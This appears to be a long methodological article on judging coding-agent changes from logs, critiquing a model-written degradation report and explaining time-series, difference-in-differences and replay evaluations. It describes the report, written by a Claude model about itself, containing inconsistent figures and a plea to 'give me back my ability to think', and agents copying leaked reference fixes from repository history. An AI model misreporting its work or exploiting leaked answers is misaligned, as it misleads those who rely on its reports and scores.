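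Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, since it arrived the day after the report's baseline for thinking length ends. But it came with a new model, and the report doesn't separate their effects. A new model can change these counts by itself. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) compared 2,837 of one user's tasks and found that Opus 4.6 made 44% more tool calls per task than Opus 4.5. The timing also isn't exact, since reads per edit stayed above 5 in the week of the launch and fell to 2.8 the week after. Vanik may have updated late, which could be checked using the version numbers in his transcripts.

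The largest weekly drop in the ratio, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before any of these changes. The first figure covers three days at most, so it may reflect a single burst of reading. But the drop is 71%, about the same as the headline drop from 6.6 to 2.0, which suggests that the ratio can shift this much just because the work changes.

### A thin baseline

Vanik used January as the baseline for good performance, but Claude Code had deleted most of that month's logs, so the baseline covers two weeks and about 1,160 edits.

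Chance alone doesn't explain the contrast with March. If the edits were independent, the 6.2% figure would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Clustering within tasks could make the margin several times wider, but the whole range would still be far below 33.7%.

More seriously, the baseline may omit much of the work that made the period look good. According to the report, the team merged 191,000 lines of code in one weekend during these two weeks. The log for the whole period contains about 1,220 edits and full-file writes, so each would have had to produce 156 lines on average. More likely, much of this code came from January sessions that no longer exist, or some February files are missing too.

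The work also changed. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. In early March, he expanded to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. One project, a system for coordinating many agents called Bureau, accounted for a quarter of March's requests to the model. Edits rose from about 83 a day in the good period to more than 930 a day in the degraded one. In total, the agent read about four times as many files as before but made 13 times as many edits.

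The new task mix alone could have lowered the ratio. Suppose the agent always reads 10 files per edit in an old, complicated project and 1.5 in a new one. If 60% of edits are in the old project, the overall ratio is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 6.6. If that share drops to 6%, the ratio is 0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × 1.5 ≈ 2.0. These numbers are invented and the shift is extreme, but the report gives no ratios by project that would rule out a smaller effect of this kind.

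Other changes could have had a similar effect. Subagents made 26% of the requests in March. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, an analysis of the main transcript alone will count an edit to an unread file. Some people on Hacker News blamed a new option that let the model keep up to a million tokens of conversation in view. An agent that still has a file in view doesn't need to read it again. One commenter suggested that dozens of agents might have left the code in a state that any model would struggle with.

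The rise in interruptions has a similar weakness as evidence. After 8 March, Vanik stopped running sessions in parallel and supervised one at a time. Someone who watches an agent closely will interrupt it more often, even if it makes the same mistakes.

### Was anyone counting before 8 March?

The count of zero stop phrases before 8 March looks like the clearest result in the report. It comes from a hook that checks the agent's last message for about 50 phrases whenever the agent stops. If the hook finds one, it logs a violation and tells the agent to continue. Vanik wrote the hook because the agent was stopping with such phrases, and added each one after a specific incident.

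The report takes its counts from the hook's own log, which can't cover anything before the hook existed. Its reference to zero violations "in the entire history" could mean that someone also searched the older messages, but the report describes no such search.

The other figures make a true zero hard to believe. The hook fired about 1.5 times per 1,000 tool calls in the degraded period. At that rate, the roughly 109,000 calls in the transition period would have produced about 165 violations. The agent was already reading less in those weeks and Vanik was interrupting it more often, yet the count is zero until 8 March, when it jumps to eight in a day. The simplest explanation is that the hook's log starts around that date, which would make the rise from 0 to 173 measurement drift.

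Running the same phrase list over every stored message since 30 January would settle the question. If the search found no matches before March, that would be the strongest evidence in the report. Someone would still need to read a sample of the matches, because the list is broad. "Getting long" would also match a comment that a function is getting long, and one Hacker News user pointed out that failures Claude calls "pre-existing" sometimes really are pre-existing.

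The report's analysis of Vanik's own words is weaker still. His use of "simplest" rose by 642%, but the word counts imply an increase from about 4 uses to 19. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) repeats the percentage but attributes the word to the model. Frustrated language is also a poor measure of an agent's performance, because it depends on what the user has come to expect. Another user found 2.2 times as many messages with swear words in his recent logs and concluded that either the model had become worse or he had become less patient.

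### Estimating thinking that nobody can read

Each thinking block has a signature, a coded string that stays in the file when the text is hidden. In the 7,146 blocks that still had their text, signature length correlated with text length at 0.97. The report uses this correlation to estimate the length of the hidden text in the other 10,725.

Anyone with the files could measure the 67% fall without this method by counting characters, because all the text was visible until 4 March. The estimates for later in March depend on the method and assume that the signature format stayed the same when the text disappeared.

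Even the visible text may not show how much the model thought. Cherny wrote that hiding the thinking means Claude Code doesn't need "thinking summaries", so the files may have contained summaries all along. Total thinking per task would also be a better measure than the median length of a block, which ignores how many blocks there are. If a model used to think once per task for 2,200 characters and now thinks four times for 600 each, the median falls by 73% while the total rises to 2,400. The February fall is probably real, since Cherny accepted that adaptive thinking could have contributed to it, but its size is uncertain.

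The report also suggests that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy. After the text was hidden, the median signature in the hour with the longest signatures was 8.8 times as long as in the hour with the shortest, up from 2.6 times. But the hour with the longest signatures contained only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before.

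Typical thinking lengths also barely changed. Before 8 March, the median was 553 characters in working hours and 607 in off-peak hours. Afterwards, it was 589 in working hours and 485 in off-peak hours. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power for its next model, Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied this, and these logs could not show its motive.

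### The model under suspicion wrote the report

Claude Opus 4.6 produced the analysis from its own session logs and ended it with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". Several people on Hacker News asked why anyone should trust a report by a model that supposedly couldn't do complex work. The model's authorship alone doesn't make the numbers wrong, and anyone with the files could recount the tool calls. But the model was writing for a user who already believed that quality had collapsed, and some of its figures are unreliable.

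The stop-phrase total of 173 is one example. The five categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

A more important error concerns the request counts. The report counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold increase, and attributes much of it to an agent that wasted effort on failed attempts. But it also counts 5,608 messages from Vanik in February. Each message normally triggers at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing. The report warns about missing data for January but not for February. Both the 80-fold increase and the estimate that wasted effort multiplied requests by 8 to 16 are therefore unusable.

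Checks like these take a few minutes and need only the published tables. Christie's report reduces the risk of copying errors by using fixed scripts to calculate most of the numbers and insert them into the text. A script can still count the wrong thing, but other people can inspect it and rerun it.

### What the users got right

Willison (2026) noted that users' complaints about Claude Code had a basis in real problems, and that these were in the harness, not the models.

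Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed the 26 March bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug had also passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

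Fixed test tasks run outside the company didn't detect the problem either. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary from 7 April, notes that Marginlab's daily tracker still showed normal performance when Laurenzo filed her complaint. A benchmark task usually runs without a break, so it wouldn't trigger a bug that requires an hour of idleness. A test that sets the effort level explicitly would also miss a change in the default. Real sessions include idle periods and default settings, so their logs can reveal faults that tests miss.

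Logs and complaints were therefore useful as signs that something was wrong. Anthropic credits the people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find and fix the faults. One transcript of an agent losing track of its reasoning after a long break would have been better evidence of the second fault than a chart of thousands of sessions.

The three faults don't explain everything people reported. They affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, the service through which other companies' programs use the model. But in a longer copy of the Hacker News thread, someone who had used a different harness since December described the same symptoms. The model may have had a problem that Anthropic hasn't identified, or people may have noticed ordinary failures more once everyone was discussing them.

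### Data that would have separated the causes

The report establishes that the agent in Vanik's surviving sessions read fewer files per edit from mid-February onwards. To find out why, an analyst would have needed to divide the same sessions in other ways or add a few records:

| Possible cause | Data that would have tested it |
|---|---|
| The new model or adaptive thinking | Reads per edit by model, harness version and thinking setting |
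| Lower default effort | The effort level in force in each session |
| More parallel sessions | The number of sessions open when each task began |
| Different projects | Reads per edit within each project, for similar tasks |
| Reading by subagents | Subagent files joined to the tasks they belonged to |
| Deteriorating code | The same kind of task run on the February and March versions of the code |

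Vanik's transcripts probably already included some of this, such as the model's name and the harness version. With a dated record of his effort settings, he could also have shown whether the March default ever applied to him.

The report also lacks a measure of success. Reading fewer files matters only if the results get worse, and an agent can sometimes edit a file correctly without having read it recently. Vanik could have drawn a random sample of tasks from each period and had someone grade the finished code without knowing the dates. He could also have counted how many merged changes the team later undid.

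Users could switch off adaptive thinking and choose their own effort level, so in April Vanik could have tested both suspected causes by running the same tasks from the same starting commits with adaptive thinking on and off, at high and medium effort. Comparing the four sets of results would have shown, even without the January logs, whether either setting made the model read less or made the finished work worse.

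## Comparing before and after without random assignment

In April, Vanik could still run tasks with the old settings. Many teams can't, because the provider has retired the old model or everyone moved to the new instruction file months ago. They have only the log, but they can still do better than comparing the averages before and after the change. If the change reached everyone at once, they can use an interrupted time series. If it reached only some people or projects, they can use difference-in-differences.

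### Interrupted time series

Suppose a team's success rate rises by one point a week, from 60% in week 0 to 79% in week 19, because users are learning to write better requests. In week 10 the team adds an instruction file that has no effect. The success rate averages 64.5% over the ten weeks before the file and 74.5% over the ten weeks after it, so comparing the averages would wrongly attribute a 10-point gain to the file.

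An interrupted time series takes the existing trend into account. The usual model is:

Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·(time since change)·after + error

Y is the success rate in a given week, and "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The table gives the values for the useless file and for one that helps:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Useless file | Helpful file |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | Success rate at week 0 | 60 | 60 |
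| b1 | Weekly trend before the change | 1 | 1 |
| b2 | Immediate jump at the change | 0 | 4 |
| b3 | Change in the weekly trend | 0 | 0.5 |

By week 19, nine weeks after the change, the helpful file's effect is 4 + 9 × 0.5 = 8.5 percentage points, so the success rate is 87.5% instead of 79%. The 79% is the counterfactual, which comes from extending the trend line from before the change, as *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* explains.

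The extended line becomes less believable the further it runs. Rising one percentage point a week, this one would pass 100% after week 40. Learning usually slows down, so a straight line can set the counterfactual too high and hide a real effect.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, say that analysts should decide in advance what shape of effect they expect, and that many don't. An instruction file should work from the first day, while a new tool may help only once people have learned to use it. An analyst who hasn't chosen a shape in advance can look for a jump, find none, and report a change in slope instead.

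### How many weeks a team needs

Results in one week tend to resemble those of the week before, because a hard project or a serving fault can last for several weeks. This is autocorrelation. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* models it as:

error this week = ρ × error last week + new random error

If ρ is 0, the weeks are independent. If ρ is positive, ordinary margins of error are usually too narrow. With a ρ of 0.4, an average over 20 weeks is only as precise as an average over 9 independent weeks. The analyst can plot the errors in date order and run a Durbin-Watson test for autocorrelation, though with only 20 weeks the test can easily miss it. The analyst can also use a regression method that allows for autocorrelation.

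A common rule of thumb is to have ten time points on each side of a change. *Implementation and Evaluation of a Wiki Involving Multiple Stakeholders Including Patients*, the plan for a trauma care study, cites this rule but indicates that ten is enough only for very large jumps. If a team has 20 tasks a week and a success rate of about 70%, the weekly rate will have a standard deviation of about 10 points by chance alone. Even without autocorrelation, a jump would have to be about 27 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it with ten weeks on each side. With 200 tasks a week, it would have to be about 9 points. Grouping the same tasks by day instead of by week gives more time points but hardly any more information.

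These numbers are so large partly because the analysis allows for a trend, which makes the standard error of the estimated jump about twice that of a simple difference between averages.

The method can't separate the effects of two changes made in the same week. If the provider updates the model in the week the instruction file is added, "after" switches from 0 to 1 for both changes at once, and b2 measures their combined effect. If the file adds 3 points and the update removes 3, the result would look like no change. If the changes come three weeks apart, the analyst can add a separate term for each, but three weeks of data will rarely be enough to distinguish their effects.

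*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The goal applied to everyone from the same date, so the researchers could not separate its effect from those of other company-wide changes at that time. They instead studied the dates on which individual developers started using AI.

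Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, show that simple averages can mislead. They dated AI adoption in 608 open-source projects by the first saved chat. After adoption, average commits per month fell from 19.2 to 7.7, and the share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9%. These averages suggest that AI slowed the projects down and made their code worse, but an interrupted time series that also adjusted for each project's age found no statistically reliable jump or change in trend for either measure. This doesn't prove that AI had no effect. In a subset of 114 larger, more mature projects, a short burst of commits was followed by a significant decline.

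### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a team gives a new instruction file to some projects and leaves the others alone:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with the new file | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Projects without it | 58% | 68% | +10 points |
| Gap between them | 2 points | 7 points | +5 points |

The unchanged projects suggest that the success rate in the changed projects would have risen by 10 points, to 70%, without the file. The estimated effect of the file is therefore 5 points. A model update in the same week doesn't bias this estimate if it helps both groups equally, because its effect cancels out. The effect of a new judge model cancels out only if the groups fail about equally often, because that effect depends on the share of tasks that fail.

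Using four success rates instead of two adds noise. With 400 independent tasks per rate, the 95% interval for the 5-point effect is about ±9 points. The team would need about 2,800 tasks per rate to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

The method also assumes parallel trends, meaning that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without the change. The groups can start at different levels, although a group that starts at 92% can't rise by 10 points.

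Nobody can observe what would have happened without the change, but earlier data can make the assumption more or less plausible. Suppose the table compares March with May. If the changed projects were also 2 points ahead in January, the assumption looks reasonable. If they were 2 points behind in January, the gap had already moved by 4 points before the change. At that pace it would reach 6 points by May, leaving only 1 point to attribute to the file.

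*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) formalizes this idea by projecting the earlier trend in the gap forward. The analyst must then assume that the trend would have continued, which nobody can observe either. A steady gap in a small log is also weak evidence, because with 400 tasks in each group, the gap for a single month has a margin of error of about ±7 points.

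If the team gave the file to projects that had just had a bad month, regression to the mean would make the file look helpful. If people in the other projects copied the file, the comparison would understate its effect.

### When projects change at different times

Often projects or people adopt a tool one after another, which is called staggered adoption. In this invented example, a tool adds 5 points in its first month and 10 in its second, and nothing else changes:

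| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, which adopts in month 2 | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Project B, which adopts in month 3 | 60% | 60% | 65% |

Between months 1 and 2, A gains 5 points and B gains none, so comparing them gives the correct effect of 5 points. Between months 2 and 3, B gains 5 points from adopting the tool, but A also gains 5 because the tool's effect on A is still growing. Using A as the comparison group for B therefore gives an estimated effect of zero.

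The older standard method, a regression with a separate term for each project and each month, mixes good and bad comparisons. Newer methods compare adopters only with projects that have not yet adopted the tool. Borusyak and colleagues' method fits a model to the months without the tool and uses that model to predict what adopters would have done without it. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method estimates the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted at the same time, then averages the results.

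### Speed and code quality after adoption

A study of people starting to use an agent can't compare success rates on agent tasks before and after, because there were no agent tasks before. Researchers instead use measures that exist with or without an agent, such as commits, merged pull requests and code complexity.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor. It dated adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, and matched these projects with 1,380 others that had the same programming language and a similar history of activity. With the Borusyak method, it estimated that lines added rose by 28.6% on average, but the gain lasted only two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for possible faults rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases persisted.

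The results for quality depend heavily on the method. Asterisks mark statistically significant results:

| Outcome | Older regression | Borusyak | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +17.8%* | +2.6% | −0.7% |
| Lines added | +82.7%* | +28.6%* | +53.6%* |
| Code warnings | +18.5%* | +30.3%* | −10.5% |
| Code complexity | +26.0%* | +41.6%* | −3.8% |

All three methods show that projects added more lines. He et al. suggest that the third method is noisy because few projects adopted Cursor in any one month, and that it adjusts for other variables differently. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement about complexity, because the third method's 95% interval, about −23% to +20%, is well below the Borusyak estimate. In another model that accounted for codebase growth, Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings.

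*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied a similar design to newer coding agents. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 117 projects that already used an AI code editor, neither changed significantly. Complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%. But the study only included projects with at least ten agent-written pull requests. This leaves out projects that tried an agent briefly and gave up, so it probably overstates the gains in speed. Warnings and complexity also differed significantly between adopters and the comparison projects in some months before adoption, which the researchers call concerning.

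Studies inside companies measure quality by how often developers later fix or reverse changes. At the company with the doubling goal, the share of changes that were reversed stayed flat. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so people may have noticed fewer faults. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that a University of Chicago study of Cursor's agent across 1,000 organisations found that output rose a lot and rates of fixes and reversals did not get worse. These findings don't necessarily conflict with those on complexity, because complicated code can work well for months before anyone struggles to change it.

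The gains in speed may also last longer inside companies. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. It used data from engineers who had adopted neither tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain did not clearly fade over four months.

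Finished software doesn't increase in proportion to the amount of code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and estimated that all generations of AI coding tools together raised commits by 180% but software releases by only 30%.

### What self-chosen adoption leaves unresolved

In all these studies, people largely chose whether and when to start using the tools. Comparing each person or project with its own past removes differences that stay constant, such as skill, but not the effects of other changes that happen at the moment of adoption. For example, a developer might install an agent the same week she starts a new project, when her commits would have jumped even without it.

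*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) names this as the main threat to its results. Its 5,346 developers made 35 more commits than expected in the month they started using Claude Code, but only 12 more than expected two months later. The novelty of the tool may have worn off, or the burst of work that prompted them to try it may have ended.

Before-and-after comparisons are least reliable for projects that have barely begun. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), ten projects went from a combined 270 commits to 1,841 after adopting the agent OpenHands. Some had made six commits or fewer beforehand, so almost any serious work would look like a large increase. The study does not attribute the 6.8-fold increase to the agent.

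Demirer and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by matching each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Both developers were actively working at the time of their matched dates, and the comparison developer was less likely to be using AI privately. However, the comparison no longer cancels out other differences between the two years.

Instruction files raise the same difficulty. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the 401 projects where an agent came first. Complexity rose by 53% in those with no AI configuration files, such as instructions for the agent, and by 27% in those with some. The files may not have caused this difference, since only 3.8% of the projects with them had committed one before the month they adopted an agent. Teams with configuration files may also have reviewed code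 more carefully or used better models, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result only as a hypothesis. The difference could also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.3 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent.

A team can learn more if it chooses who starts first by something other than enthusiasm, such as the order in which licences expire. Choosing at random is even better.

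### False dates, unaffected outcomes and other windows

Several simple checks can expose a false effect. One is to repeat the analysis as if the change had happened on an earlier date, using only data from before the real change. In the example with the useless file, the analyst could pretend that it arrived in week 5. The average success rate is 62% in weeks 0–4 and 67% in weeks 5–9, so comparing averages shows a 5-point effect even though nothing changed in week 5. The analyst would then know not to trust the 10-point effect at the real date.

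With a longer log, the analyst can try many false dates for the change. If the estimated effect is as large at a quarter of them as at the real date, the real estimate is not unusual.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested a false date of 6 October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. A long-running difference between adopters and other engineers is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 24% gain, though it could explain part of it. This test can't detect a problem that began at the same time as the real change, such as adopters starting a busy project in January.

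In the company study, He and colleagues tested whether AI users gained more than other developers after three new models came out. They also tested a fake release dated August 2025. On a log scale, the estimates were +0.16, −0.01 and −0.25 for the real releases and +0.09 for the fake one. None was statistically significant, so the study found no evidence that the new models gave AI users an extra gain.

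Another check is to measure an outcome that the change should not affect. For example, a new instruction file that tells the agent to run the tests before it finishes should not improve its answers to questions about existing code. If the success rate on bug fixes rises by 12 points and accuracy on these questions rises by 8, something else has probably helped both. The check works only if the same outside influences could affect the second outcome and that outcome has room to change. If the agent already answers 97% of the questions correctly, a flat result is only weak evidence that nothing else helped.

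A related test applies the same analysis to a different intervention. Demirer and colleagues ran their analysis on developers who adopted tools without AI, such as a paid GitHub plan, and found very small effects. If developers tend to adopt any new tool just before they get busy, these tools should have appeared to raise output too.

The analyst should also vary the period under study, for example by trying windows of four, eight and twelve weeks, both with and without the week of the change. In the Cursor study, commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, but by only 2.6% on average over all the months after adoption, so a team that stopped measuring after four weeks would have greatly overestimated the longer-term effect.

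The same applies to other reasonable choices in the analysis. At the company with the doubling goal, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Estimates of how much a developer's output rose on adopting AI were much smaller and varied with the method:

| Method | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Each developer's own past, with one term for the period after the goal was set | +42% |
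| The same, with a separate term for every calendar month | +22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +18% |
| Borusyak | +14% |

The last two estimates are not statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that both are too low because they count the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a calendar effect instead of an effect of AI. Their preferred estimate, 46%, also includes gains that grew as developers used AI more, although developers may have used it more because they were busier. An analyst should choose the main method before seeing any results and publish the results of the other methods alongside it.

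## Testing the old and new setups side by side

Interrupted time series and difference-in-differences estimate the counterfactual from other weeks or other projects. If the old and new setups both still run, a team can observe the counterfactual more directly by replaying logged tasks under each setup or by randomly assigning each new task to one of them.

### Replaying a logged task

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new instruction file helps. It draws 100 tasks at random from its log and takes each one through four steps:

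1. Restore the files as they were when the user sent the request, including uncommitted changes and the versions of any tools.
2. Give the original request to the agent with the old file and, in a separate copy, to the agent with the new file. Keep everything else the same.
3. Repeat both runs several times, alternating between the setups so that a fault at the provider affects both.
4. Remove anything that identifies the setup, shuffle the results, and score them against criteria written beforehand.

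The team has to rerun the old setup as well as the new one. The logged outcome isn't comparable with an unattended replay, because a user helped during the original run and the model may have changed since.

Repeated runs matter because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run the researchers picked. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to make its output as predictable as possible, did not remove the variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that many published improvements are only 2 to 3 points, so they could be the result of this kind of variation.

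### Restoring more than the files

Restoring a repository is easy if someone recorded the commit, but restoring everything else the agent consulted is harder. Datadog, a monitoring software company, has an agent called Bits Investigation that looks for the causes of computer system failures. Barton reports in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that the developers first tried rerunning investigations on live systems. But the systems kept changing, and nobody could repeat an investigation once the measurements behind it had expired.

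Datadog now stores each past investigation as a test case. It contains the true cause of the failure, which the agent never sees, and a snapshot of the signals available at the time, such as where to find memory readings, logs and records of recent software releases. The agent works inside this reconstructed environment, and the platform compares the agent's conclusion with the true cause.

The first snapshots contained only signals connected to the failure, which made the agent look more accurate than it was in real investigations. Datadog widened them to include unrelated services, such as those from the same team or with similar names. It had to discard many early cases because the signals it had left out no longer existed. The number of cases fell by 35% and the pass rate by roughly 11%, but Barton reports that the results then predicted how the agent performed in production.

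A snapshot that includes more than the old agent read also makes the comparison fairer. The new agent may look for evidence that the old one never requested, and without a wide snapshot, it won't find what would have been available in real use. For a coding team, the snapshot might include the software packages, a copy of the issue tracker and any web pages the agent could have needed.

One of Datadog's changes shows why such a set is useful. The developers added a feature that gave the agent the name of the affected service at the start, and it worked in a handful of test cases. In other investigations, the feature pulled in irrelevant signals and made the results worse, which the team noticed only after many had failed.

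### When the answer is already in the repository

Somebody has usually fixed the bug in a logged coding task. If the restored repository still contains the later commits, the agent can find the fix and copy it.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that a set of 300 benchmark tasks included the later history, which contained the reference fixes. It tested eight models with and without that history, and none scored higher without it. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each model ran only once in each condition, so the smallest of these drops could be chance. When a leak helps one setup by 8 points and another by 2, it creates a false gap of 6 points between them.

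The obvious remedy is to delete everything after the starting commit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a test of whether this changes the results, in which the agent runs on both the original copy and one with the same files but no later history. If the agent wasn't using the later commits, the two scores should differ only by chance.

Earlier history can also contain the answer. In a case from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), the bug description called the fault a regression, meaning an old problem had returned. The agent searched the history for the issue number, found a commit with the change it needed, and followed it almost line by line. That benchmark now deletes the whole history. A team replaying its own work should usually keep the earlier commits, since an agent on the real task would have had them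 and searching them is sensible.

The agent can also find a public fix through a web search, so blocking only the history or only the web isn't enough. Neither measure helps if the fix was in a newer model's training data. For public code, the safest tasks are those people finished after both models' training cutoffs.

### When the user's replies no longer fit

You can replay a user's first message as it stands, but later messages were replies to the old agent. Suppose a programmer asked for an export button, the old agent put it in a menu, and she wrote "no, in the toolbar". If the new agent puts the button in the toolbar straight away, replaying her correction will only confuse it.

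This affects a large share of longer sessions. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user message. Limiting the replay to tasks that took a single request avoids the problem, but the result then applies only to such tasks. Another option is to stop each run when the agent first hands its work back and score the work at that point. This is fair to both setups, but it gives no credit to one that responds better to corrections.

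A third option is to have a language model play the user. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests whether such simulated users respond to what the agent does. For each recorded session, it runs two versions of Claude Code, one instructed to repeat the actions that the real user objected to and the other instructed to avoid them. With a good simulated user, the second version should do better. A simulator that imitates the recorded replies might sound like the real person and still complain about mistakes that the new agent never made. A team that uses simulated users should therefore run a check like this on its own sessions first.

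### Why a set of past failures flatters the new setup

Teams often build test sets from failed tasks because they want to fix those failures. Datadog, for example, looks for its hardest cases partly by searching negative feedback. Test sets built this way help find weaknesses, but they are a poor way to compare two setups.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 500 easy tasks and a 50% chance on each of 500 hard ones. It will fail about 50 easy tasks and 250 hard ones. If the team reruns the same agent on those 300 failures, it will succeed on about 45 of the easy ones and 125 of the hard ones, or 57% of them. Because of this regression to the mean, a new setup that changed nothing would seem to fix more than half of the failures.

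Rerunning the old setup too removes this error but not a second one. In the following invented example, the two setups are equally good, and each gets the same result on a task every time:

| | All 1,000 tasks | The 200 tasks the old setup failed |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 700 | 0 |
| Only the old setup succeeds | 100 | 0 |
| Only the new setup succeeds | 100 | 100 |
| Neither succeeds | 100 | 100 |
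| Old setup's success rate | 80% | 0% |
| New setup's success rate | 80% | 50% |

The tasks that the old setup failed include every task that the new setup fixes but none that it breaks, while a random sample of all tasks includes both kinds. Barton describes a new reasoning strategy that looked great on a small subset of Datadog's cases, until the weekly run of the full set showed that it had made the agent worse.

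The team also needs fresh tasks if it used the old ones to design the change. *Claw-SWE-Bench* includes a harness that an automatic process improved using feedback from the benchmark's own tasks. With one model, this harness scored 74.9%, compared with 71.5% for the original. The researchers warn against treating such gains as evidence that the harness is better, because the other harnesses weren't improved using the test tasks. The same problem arises when a person writes an instruction file after reading 50 failed transcripts and then tests it on those 50 tasks.

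### Counting the tasks where the setups differ

Because both setups attempt the same tasks, the analyst can compare them task by task. Suppose each runs 100 tasks once:

| | Old setup succeeds | Old setup fails |
|---|---|---|
| New setup succeeds | 60 | 18 |
| New setup fails | 8 | 14 |

The new setup succeeds on 78 tasks and the old one on 68. The 74 tasks with the same result don't show which setup is better, so the test uses only the other 26. The new setup succeeds on 18 of these and the old one on 8. If the setups were equally good, each of the 26 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time (exact two-sided p = 0.08).

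McNemar's test, a common approximation, divides the difference by the square root of the number of disagreements. Here it gives (18 − 8)/√26 = 1.96, with a p-value just below 0.05. An analyst who tries both tests can therefore get a "significant" result by reporting only the lower p-value. It is better to choose the test beforehand and report the effect size, here a gain of 10 points with a 95% interval from about 0 to 20. If the same proportions held in 200 tasks, the split would be 36 to 16 and the exact p-value would be below 0.01.

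With pairing, a team would need about 200 replayed tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference like the one in the table. If each setup ran on different tasks, the team would need about 310 per setup, or 620 in total.

Repeating runs makes the comparison more precise, up to a point. The table below assumes that results vary a lot between runs and that the new setup's true effect differs from task to task, with a standard deviation of 20 points:

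| Tasks | Runs per setup on each task | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | ±10 points |
| 100 | 3 | 600 | ±7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | ±5 points |
| 300 | 1 | 600 | ±6 points |

With 600 runs split evenly between the two setups, running 300 tasks once on each setup gives a slightly better answer than running 100 tasks three times on each. But restoring a task takes a person's time, while another run takes only computing time, so a small team may still prefer to run 100 tasks three times. The team should then calculate the difference between the two setups' success rates on each task and test whether the average of those 100 differences is zero, rather than treat the repeated runs as 300 separate tasks.

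Even after many runs, a single task's success rate remains uncertain. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran each question 64 times and still found wide intervals for individual questions. With 64 runs and a 50% success rate, the margin of error is about ±12 percentage points.

### Reweighting the log instead

Replay costs money, and some tasks, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be safely repeated. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate a new setup's results from old logs alone. A policy is a rule for making choices, and the method gives more weight to logged choices that the new policy would make more often:

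weight = probability of the logged choice under the new policy / its probability under the old policy

Suppose a team's software randomly sends each task to a cheap or an expensive model and records the odds. Easy tasks have a 10% chance of going to the expensive model, and hard ones have a 50% chance. Out of 1,000 tasks, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The expensive model gets 80 of the easy tasks and succeeds on 76. It also gets 100 of the hard ones and succeeds on 60. The team wants to estimate how often the expensive model would succeed if it got every task.

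The expensive model's raw success rate is 136 out of 180, or 76%, which is too low because the model received more than its share of hard tasks. The new policy chooses the expensive model with probability 1, so the weight is 1/0.1 = 10 for an easy task and 1/0.5 = 2 for a hard one. The weighted estimate is (76 × 10 + 60 × 2)/1,000 = 88%.

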